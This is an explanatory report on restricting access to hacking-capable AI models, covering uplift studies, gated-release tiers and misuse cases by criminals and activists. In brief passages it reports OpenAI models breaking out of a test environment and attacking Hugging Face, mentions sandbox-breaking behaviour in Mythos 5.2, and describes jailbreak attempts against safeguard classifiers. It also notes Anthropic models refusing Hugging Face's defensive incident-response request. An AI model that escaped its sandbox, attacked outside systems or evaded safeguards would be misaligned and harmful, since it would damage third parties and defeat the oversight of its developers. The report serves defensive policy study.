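# Restricting access to AI models that can hack: effects on state and non-state attackers

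## The attackers, the models and the ways access is restricted

Since April 2026, two American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have restricted some of their models, or some abilities of those models, to users they have vetted. These models can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Such a gated release gives software makers, banks and security firms access that the general public does not have. The developers hope that defenders will use this time to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

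Suppose a developer builds a model that can break into a well-maintained server through a flaw nobody else knows about, and decides to withhold it. A foreign intelligence service, a ransomware gang and a teenager with a grudge against a school would all have liked to use the model, but the decision may not hold them back equally. The intelligence service employs people to find such flaws, and the teenager may never have needed so strong a tool.

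### Who attacks

Attackers differ in skill, money, patience and goals. The classes below are rough, and a person or team can fit more than one.

| Attacker | Skill | Money and staff | Patience | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State service | Often high, but uneven between countries and teams | Steady budget, specialists, contractors | Months or years | Espionage, sabotage, sometimes theft |
| Mid-level group | Real technical skill, few specialists | Limited; criminal groups must cover their costs | Weeks to months | Ransom and theft; espionage for some state-backed teams |
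| Activists | Mostly modest, with the occasional expert | Volunteers, little money | Short, tied to events | Publicity, disruption, leaks |
| Opportunistic attacker | Varies | Spends little, gives up when costs rise | Short | Whatever is easy and pays |
| Novice | Almost none | Almost none | Usually short | Curiosity, status, grievance, small sums |

A state service is an intelligence or military body that hacks for a government, together with the contractors who work for it. An opportunistic attacker attacks only when tools are cheap and easy to get. Most novices are opportunistic attackers, but a competent programmer can be one too, because the term describes behaviour rather than ability.

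State attackers, whom a government pays and shields from arrest, vary widely in skill, though people often use "state" to mean "sophisticated". In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations with a high degree of automation. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of Anthropic's first gated release, the group's hacking tools were fairly unsophisticated and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. A government with a small budget may field a team weaker than a good ransomware gang. Even a first-rate state hacking service often uses a stolen password or an old flaw when that is enough, and saves its rare tools for targets that need them. Just Security also warns that the new models could bring high-end hacking within reach of many more governments, as well as criminal groups. Governments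 that lack a first-rate service today have the most to gain from this.

### Flaws and the stages of an intrusion

All large programs contain mistakes, and some mistakes let an outsider do things that only the owner should be able to do. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. A known flaw has a published description and a fix, but remains open on the many systems whose owners have not installed the fix. According to Just Security, owners usually install a fix weeks to months after its release. Zero-days are scarce and lose much of their value once defenders notice them. Anyone can read about known flaws for free, and these are enough to attack many targets.

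To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Writing exploits has taken experts a good deal of time, and attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, according to Just Security. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the restricted models, stood out most clearly at writing exploits. Bruce Schneier and David Lie report in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay in Schneier on Security, that the model turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship had managed two.

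A working exploit is seldom enough for a whole attack. Intruders begin with reconnaissance, studying the target from outside. They then get in through a flaw, a stolen password or a deceptive email. Once inside, they try to gain an administrator's powers, map the network and move from one machine to the next, which specialists call lateral movement. After that, they copy files, encrypt them for ransom or stay to monitor the target. These stages require different skills, and a mistake at any of them can expose the intruder. A model that only finds flaws is therefore of little use to someone who cannot do the rest. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it described them as strong at several of the other stages too, which would make them more useful to attackers who lack a team.

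### How developers restrict a model

Complete withholding is the simplest method: named partners can use the model and nobody else can. Anthropic chose this for Mythos Preview.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has mostly released models in pairs, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans) that limit what users can do. Mythos, the version for vetted users, launched without the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen traffic. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on a stronger model's outputs), an older, weaker Claude model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

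Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its tests of offensive hacking. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, so they only show how well the classifiers stop an attacker who asks plainly. To test the safeguards against more determined attackers, Anthropic ran a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards generally, but the UK's AISI, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods entirely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the people using them before the methods work at scale.

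OpenAI relaxes refusals on its general models for vetted users and also trains separate models for security work. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the latest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, beats the general model GPT-6 Astra on most hacking-related tasks even when Astra does not refuse. An attacker who fully defeated Astra's safeguards would therefore still lack GPT-6 Cyber, whereas one who fully defeated Fable's would have roughly what Mythos users have, since Fable and Mythos are the same model.

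By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer can neither watch what they do nor recall the model. Defenders use this freedom too. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help with the response, but they refused. It turned to an open Chinese model instead, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*.

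### Gated releases from April to November 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company did not plan to make it generally available. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

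A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI gave vetted security firms, organisations and researchers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model with fewer refusals and some added abilities. It also widened Trusted Access for Cyber, a vetting programme it had begun in February, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) sets out a different principle from Anthropic's. It argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, so access should be based on identity checks and objective criteria that many people can meet. OpenAI thought it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves. Schneier and Lie similarly objected that the some fifty companies with access to Mythos, however well chosen, cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community, and that one private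 firm was deciding whose systems got protection first.

Both programmes then grew quickly. OpenAI put GPT-5.5-Cyber into limited preview on 7 May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 it had started with (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after which both developers were running two-tier systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). US export controls interrupted the availability of the new models almost immediately. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reported their return on 1 July.

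In August OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for specialised models. OpenAI said it aimed to get advanced AI to trusted defenders before attackers could use such abilities at scale. This is the idea of a defender-first window, a period when vetted defenders have a capability and attackers do not.

On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that the public would get the model soon but that only a small group of testers would get its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also block some legitimate defensive work. Astra's safeguards were stricter than its predecessor's but imperfect. Forlini wrote that in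 one evaluation Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same day, Anthropic released two updated models, Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, at first for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers and with stricter identity checks and monitoring. Anthropic released the current Claude pair four days later. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model in two versions, with Mythos now open to applications from organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the public version, blocked 55 percent fewer requests in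 early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before.

### Who can get in now

The current terms are much more open than those of April. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, expanded on 6 October, has three tiers. OpenAI has two, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Penetration testing, which appears in several of these tiers, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

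| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of flaws | Identity or business verification; decision usually within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of professional standing, staff background checks; up to 75 users |
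| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Review in collaboration with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, checking of flaws and fixes | Identity or trust verification; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |

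Every Anthropic tier includes Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that vary by tier. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can therefore apply for the kind of model that about fifty organisations had in April, although not for its full offensive use. OpenAI is stricter at the lower level, where its newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and it generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

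Price does almost nothing to restrict access. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as the public Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A ransomware gang could easily pay that, but it cannot honestly show that it has a registered business, a record of lawful testing or permission from the people it means to attack.

### Uplift and delay

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for help towards serious harm that the attacker could not have found elsewhere. The difference matters because a restriction accomplishes less when attackers can find similar help elsewhere.

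A substitute is anything else that gives an attacker roughly the restricted capability. It might be an open-weight model, a public model whose safeguards the attacker has got around, somebody else's account, or a staff of human experts. It could also be an older model in a better harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and plan of work. OpenAI noted in April that good harnesses were already making existing models more capable. The delay a restriction causes is the time until the attacker has a substitute good enough for the purpose.

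Some invented numbers show how uplift and delay come apart. Score what an attacker can do from 0 to 10.

| Attacker | Alone | With the restricted model | With the best substitute | Uplift | Lost through restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ransomware gang | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Strong state service | 8 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Of these attackers, the novice gains the most from the model but loses little from the restriction, because a weaker model that anyone can download can do most of the same tasks. The gang gains less from the model but has no comparable substitute, so it loses the most while access is restricted. The effect also depends on the attacker's purpose. If the novice is targeting a school with a flaw that has been known for two years, a score of 5 may be enough, and the restriction causes no delay.

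Real scores are scarce, and people dispute even their order. Schneier and Lie expect a model to multiply the expertise an attacker already has, above all in specialised fields such as medical devices and industrial controls, which would give some skilled attackers the largest uplift. They also report that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If that held generally, attackers would already have had substitutes in April, and withholding Mythos Preview would have delayed hardly anyone. But a flaw is easier to find once its description is public, and Aisle's result does not settle whether those models could have produced the Firefox exploits. Just Security takes a middle position, that restriction "only buys time" because rival developers, including Chinese ones, catch up within months. The delay will differ from one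 attacker to the next, even when they are all waiting for the same model.

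## What AI adds for attackers with little skill

Researchers can measure uplift by giving some people a model, denying it to others and comparing how far each group gets. The UK's AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to do this with people below expert level. RAND's first results, in May 2026, suggested that AI gave novices little help. Four weeks later, RAND published a retest with newer tools, and the results were almost completely different.

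### A trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants were a mix of novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had no AI. Everyone attempted "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a person breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden piece of text as proof. RAND had arranged the challenges into three attack chains of differing difficulty, each covering an attack from start to finish.

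Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. The trial was small for its purpose. With 40 novices in each group, for example, chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by up to 22 points either way, so a gain of 18 points could reflect a large effect or no effect.

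Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI helped more by giving people some basic knowledge, or the motivation to keep going, than by assisting them throughout. Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half of them met at least one, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-up messages.

The need to succeed at every step helps explain why advice did so little for completion. If a chain has eight steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance at each, the novice will complete the whole chain 0.4 percent of the time. A chatbot that raises the chance at each step to 60 percent would raise the completion rate to 1.7 percent, which is about one extra finisher in a group of 78 people, about half the size of RAND's trial. A tool that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would complete the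 chain in 66 percent of attempts.

A study that counts steps should therefore detect help that a study of completed attacks misses. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, either with code from mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A task-by-task comparison also favored the group with the code but was not statistically significant. The effect is probably real but modest, because one more step seldom amounts to a successful attack.

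### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported the retest in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). They gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two models that anyone could buy. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. In the trial, people with eight hours and a chatbot had failed at the harder challenges. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and they stepped in only when a process hung.

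Someone using a chatbot to hack still has to describe the problem, pick out the part of the answer that applies, run the commands, interpret the error messages and know which ones to report back. A novice can get any of these steps wrong without noticing. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the results and tries something else when a command fails, so the user mostly just supplies a goal.

The models had also improved. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models could do with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled between August 2025, when the trial's models date from, and April 2026. RAND changed both the model and the way it was used between its two tests, so their results cannot show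 how much each change contributed.

Tests by the security company Forescout suggest that better models account for much of the difference. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that 93 percent of the models Forescout tried in 2025 failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, half of the models it tried produced a simple exploit on their own, and two, Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, also produced a harder one.

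These results suggest that attackers with little skill can also get substantial uplift. Schneier and Lie expected a model to multiply an attacker's existing expertise, so someone with almost none would gain almost nothing. That fairly describes the chatbots of 2025, at least on hard tasks. But if an agent can reach a certain skill level alone, anyone who can start it reaches that level too, and the least skilled users gain the most.

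### How far the retest carries over to real attacks

Researchers, rather than novices, ran the retest, using prompts that a novice might type. It is therefore good evidence of how well such prompts work, but weaker evidence of how well novices would do. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical users would find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, though they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with the installation. In at least one run, a model found and used the progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which makes that run a less reliable measure of the model's own ability. It also suggests that a company that cleans up only partly after one intrusion may make the next one easier.

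The targets matter more, because someone designed each challenge to have a solution, whereas a real attacker does not know whether a given system has a way in. Nobody defended the practice systems during the attack by watching the network, cutting off suspicious connections or changing passwords. AISI's own tests also lacked active defenders, and The Decoder reported that AISI could not tell from them whether even Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

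Active defenders might catch a novice's agent more often than they would catch an expert. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. Unlike an experienced intruder, a novice may not know which actions set off alarms, or even that there are alarms. But detection helps only if somebody responds in time, and many schools, clinics and small firms have nobody on watch at night. Hultquist added that a thief may only need to get the data out before anyone responds.

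RAND tested only the attacker's side. Defenders can run the same agents on their own systems and fix the flaws they find, and Sperisen and colleagues note that tests like theirs leave this out. The retest shows that novices can do more than before, but it does not measure how many more of their attacks would succeed once defenders use AI too.

### What skill still adds

If AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, the gap between them narrows, which researchers call skill-levelling. RAND's trial gave a hint of this, with novices gaining 18 points and technical participants 5. Part of that difference could be a ceiling effect, since AI can do little for people who would have finished an easy chain anyway. Che and colleagues found that weaker performers closed 47 percent of the gap to the top performers when they had AI-written code. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because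 people who do unusually badly in one round tend to do better in the next, with or without help.

A much larger contest gave similar results. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition in November 2025, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 percent. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. Strong teams gained more in speed. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report by the organiser, Hack The Box, which sells security training, states that elite AI teams were 4.1 times faster. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so those that did may have been keener or better prepared, which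 makes these figures less reliable than those of a randomised trial.

Skill counts for more when the task has no set solution. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 40 penetration testers in pairs of similar experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running a cheap Chinese model from DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to find and demonstrate as many weaknesses as they could in a simulated company network. The researchers also ran the agent alone on the same network.

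| | Average score | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| Testers without AI | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers with AI | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone (one run) | 76 | No |

Running the agent alone is roughly like giving it to a complete novice, who would have a capable tool but couldn't direct it. The agent found 22 valid weaknesses and beat the average of both groups, though the highest individual score, 158, came from a tester without AI. It never got past the outer, internet-facing systems. It kept working on one application there, while 12 of the 13 AI-assisted testers who got inside went in through another. This is weak evidence because the agent ran only once, and another run might have gone better.

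The testers sometimes contributed expertise and sometimes just persistence. When the agent reported that it had exhausted its options, one tester asked it to search more broadly and got into the internal network. Another tester stopped after the same report. A novice could easily have asked for a broader search, so the distinction between steering an agent and just persisting is less clear than the averages suggest.

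### Ability without skill

The security writer Bruce Schneier made a broader version of this argument in June 2026 in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, published on Schneier on Security. He argues that for most of history, people needed the skill to do something before they had the ability to do it, and that computers have separated the two. "Script kiddies", people who run hacking tools that others wrote, were an early example. AI widens the gap because a model can carry out an attack with little direction. Schneier thinks this is dangerous partly because people who get an ability from a machine skip the training that would also instil a professional ethic. Doctors, for example, know how to poison people, but they also learn that ethic during their long training.

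RAND's retest supports the claim about ability, at least for systems with known kinds of weakness and nobody defending them. Script kiddies used to depend on a more skilled person to write and share code that exploits even a known flaw. Sperisen and colleagues point out that Claude Code can now write and run that code on demand. Novices no longer have to wait for a ready-made tool to circulate, so system owners have less time to install a fix.

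Early evidence from criminals themselves was less dramatic. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with the scripts they already had, and that newcomers valued the company and status of a hacking community as much as the knowledge. The study was published in March 2026, before RAND's retest, and mostly covers habits formed around chatbots and early coding assistants. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that by June a beginner had used vague prompts to breach 14 companies with AI agents, though the beginner's own work had serious flaws.

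Schneier's point about ethics is harder to test, and the comparison with medicine is loose because teenagers can learn to hack without anything like medical school. Many people learn in the same underground communities that trade in stolen data, and Hughes and colleagues describe a culture there that prizes technical mastery and distrusts authority. Beginners who skip that training may not miss much that would have taught them moral restraint, but they would also skip a long delay during which many presumably lose interest or mature.

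The number of attackers AI adds may matter more than any new kinds of attack it makes possible. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, recalls the two criminals who breached Uber in 2016. They had collected more than 100,000 working logins but had used only two when they were arrested. If easy targets have long outnumbered the people able to attack them, more unskilled attackers would mean more break-ins, even if none of them can do anything experts could not already do.

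### What a gate still keeps from novices

Opus 4.6 was already on general sale when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. The restriction therefore denied very little to a novice who wants to attack a system with old, unfixed flaws. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many such systems or will be able to very soon. The same is partly true of what an attacker does after breaking in. On AISI's 32-step cyber range, a simulated company network, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 about 16, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole range, though only in a minority of attempts.

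The difference was far larger for up-to-date software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Anthropic's models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the damage on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Using Mythos Preview did not require security expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

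Those engineers were professional programmers at the company that built the model, so they don't represent attackers with little skill well. Other early users had more difficulty. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that the restricted models might still need significant human expertise in real settings. If so, some of what the access restrictions withheld was more useful to a ransomware gang than to a novice.

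Access restrictions probably protect mainly those organisations that install updates promptly but have nobody watching their networks from novices. A novice using an older model would struggle to break into such a network, but nobody would notice a noisy intruder who did. An organisation that leaves known flaws unpatched gets almost no protection, because the models on general sale are enough to attack it.

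For novices, then, safeguards on public models matter more than withholding the strongest one. Refusals should also stop novices most easily, since they may not know how to rephrase a request or do the missing step themselves. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting the spread of new harms in the criminal underground. RAND likewise advises developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers while they continue to develop advanced capabilities. But safeguards on commercial models work only on people who use those models. Sabin reported that by November 2026, attackers could download a free harness and pair it with an open-weight model. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said such models were "getting close to frontier-level capabilities".

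## What AI adds for criminal groups and activists

Ransomware gangs and experienced activists usually know how to break into a network, but they lack people and time. Somebody has to study each target, adapt the tools, sort the stolen files and, in a gang, negotiate with the victim. A model that takes over part of this work could help them a great deal, even if it teaches them nothing new.

### The claim that mid-level groups gain most

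*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the security company CrowdStrike's view that attackers with moderate resources will very probably gain more from AI than any others. Such attackers know enough to check and use a model's output, but have lacked the staff to work quickly and against many targets at once. Novices often cannot tell when the output is wrong. CSIS gives the example of two ransomware programs that had the same encryption mistakes because both used code from WormGPT, an AI tool for criminals. Strong state services gain less because they already had most of what AI offers.

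CrowdStrike's examples of this middle group are North Korea and Akira, a ransomware gang that has hit more than 250 organisations. Since the group includes both a state and a criminal gang, the claim is about hackers' resources rather than whom they work for. Akira fits the explanation only loosely, because a gang with that many victims does not obviously lack scale.

CrowdStrike sells protection against such groups, and most companies have more reason to fear a ransomware gang than a foreign intelligence service. Its assessment may still be right, but this commercial interest makes independent evidence more valuable. Two results fit the assessment. In a study by Yu and colleagues, most penetration testers got further into the network with an AI agent than the agent did alone. In the NeuroGrid contest, AI sped up the best teams less than the field as a whole. Together these results suggest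 that mid-level attackers gain the most from AI, though neither compared novices, mid-level attackers and experts on the same task.

The argument about checking output has weakened because agents now correct many of their own failures, so users no longer have to notice them. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* described a ransomware attack known as JadePuffer, in which a single hacker used agents to write exploits, steal data and negotiate with the victim. At one point an agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and continued the attack.

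Some mistakes, however, cause no error message. An analyst at the security company Expel told Axios that the model may have invented the bitcoin address in the JadePuffer case, and that the attack encrypted the victim's data so that it could not be recovered. An experienced gang would probably have checked both, because a victim who cannot get the data back has little reason to pay. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the company that uncovered the attack, thinks someone with no ransomware skills could carry out the same kind of operation. Such a person may well be able to do the damage, but collecting the ransom seems to take more care.

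### Skill and risk among 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has data on more attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to techniques in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a three-part risk score from 0 to 100.

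| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the attacker, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | A model capable of the requested help, and access through a programming interface or an agent such as Claude Code |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential harm to which the AI contributed |

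The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques in both periods, so the increase came from riskier uses rather than more of them. Low- and mid-skilled attackers increasingly wanted help inside networks they had already entered, but such use was still uncommon over the year. Only 54 accounts used a model for lateral movement, compared with 560 that used one to develop malware.

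Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, partly because the scoring gives a lot of weight to lateral movement and similar activities. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may explain some of the rise over the year. If Anthropic's investigators got better at spotting live intrusions, the share of risky accounts would go up even if attackers behaved as before.

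Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and compared it with what remained. The correlation was only 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared is about 0.08). Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who get the most from AI are not necessarily the more skilled ones.

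The true relationship between skill and risk could be stronger than this. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and tool use, and an expert who types a lazy prompt can look like a beginner. Such errors pull a correlation towards zero. The choice of accounts may also have weakened the correlation. Anthropic could include only accounts that it had caught and knew a good deal about, and an account can attract attention either because its user is skilled or because its user does a lot of harm. Unskilled people who did little harm would then be missing from the sample, and including them would have strengthened the correlation.

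Risk scores also do not measure uplift, because they include factors that the attacker supplies, such as intent and evasion. A weak correlation between skill and risk does not contradict CrowdStrike's claim. If mid-level attackers gained most, risk would rise with skill and then fall, and the correlation could be close to zero because it measures only the linear part of a relationship. Average scores for each skill level would test the claim much better. The published results do not compare state with non-state attackers either.

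### A criminal collective and a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail on what attackers used AI for. It describes individual operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One case, which Anthropic labels GTG-50014, involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The affiliates took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same intrusion yielded login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34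 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The affiliates worked fast, in one case going from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They often gave the AI a general goal and left the details to it, without really understanding the systems they were in. Their security was uneven, and one operator left parts of the operation's infrastructure exposed. But they had a supply of stolen passwords, experience with extortion and places to sell data, none of which a novice would have. The AI did much of the work between obtaining the passwords and selling the data or extorting the victims, which is roughly what one would expect from CrowdStrike's claim.

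In the other case, GTG-50029, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software providers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The stolen databases, an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes, included records of party members and donors and applications from students, some of them minors. A platform for managing political campaigns lost about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

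The activist then combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows of other data, including national health identifiers, and built a search engone on the dark web where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. A small team of programmers might once have needed weeks to build such a service. For an activist who wants to expose people, help with building it may have mattered as much as the help with breaking in, because raw databases do little harm until somebody makes them easy to search.

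Neither case shows what the same people would have managed without AI. ShinyHunters already had a record of large thefts, and it is unclear how skilled the activist was before using AI. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases, so the activist probably did far better than most by getting into one target in three. The cases do show that these attackers did not need a restricted model. They used Claude models that were on general sale, which the activist accessed with stolen keys. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos.

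### Why cheaper attacks reach smaller victims

Anthropic thinks AI mainly changes how much work an attack takes. A stolen customer database is worth about the same whoever steals it, but stealing it now takes fewer hours of skilled work. This changes which victims are worth attacking.

For a gang that wants money, an attack is worth attempting if the chance of success (*p*) times the payoff (*V*) is greater than the cost of trying (*c*), so the payoff must be greater than *c*/*p*. If a gang succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt takes $4,000 worth of its members' time, victims who would pay less than $40,000 are not worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $400, that minimum falls to $4,000. The table shows the expected profit per attempt for three invented targets.

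| Target | Payoff if the attack succeeds | Profit per attempt at a cost of $4,000 | Profit per attempt at a cost of $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturer | $500,000 | $46,000 | $49,600 |
| Clinic | $30,000 | –$1,000 | $2,600 |
| Small shop | $6,000 | –$3,400 | $200 |

Attacking the manufacturer was already profitable, and cheaper labour raises the profit by only about 8 percent. But cheaper labour also makes it worthwhile to attack the clinic and the shop, which used to be safe because they weren't worth the trouble.

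AI saves time as well as money. If a member's time is worth $50 an hour, an attempt that used to take 80 hours now takes 8. A gang of four that works 8,000 hours a year between them could make 100 attempts before and can make 1,000 now. Suppose there are 150 companies as rewarding as the manufacturer. The gang used to run out of time before it had attacked them all, so it would have left the clinics alone even if they had been slightly profitable. Now it can attack all 150 companies and 850 clinics, and would expect to succeed at 85 of the clinics.

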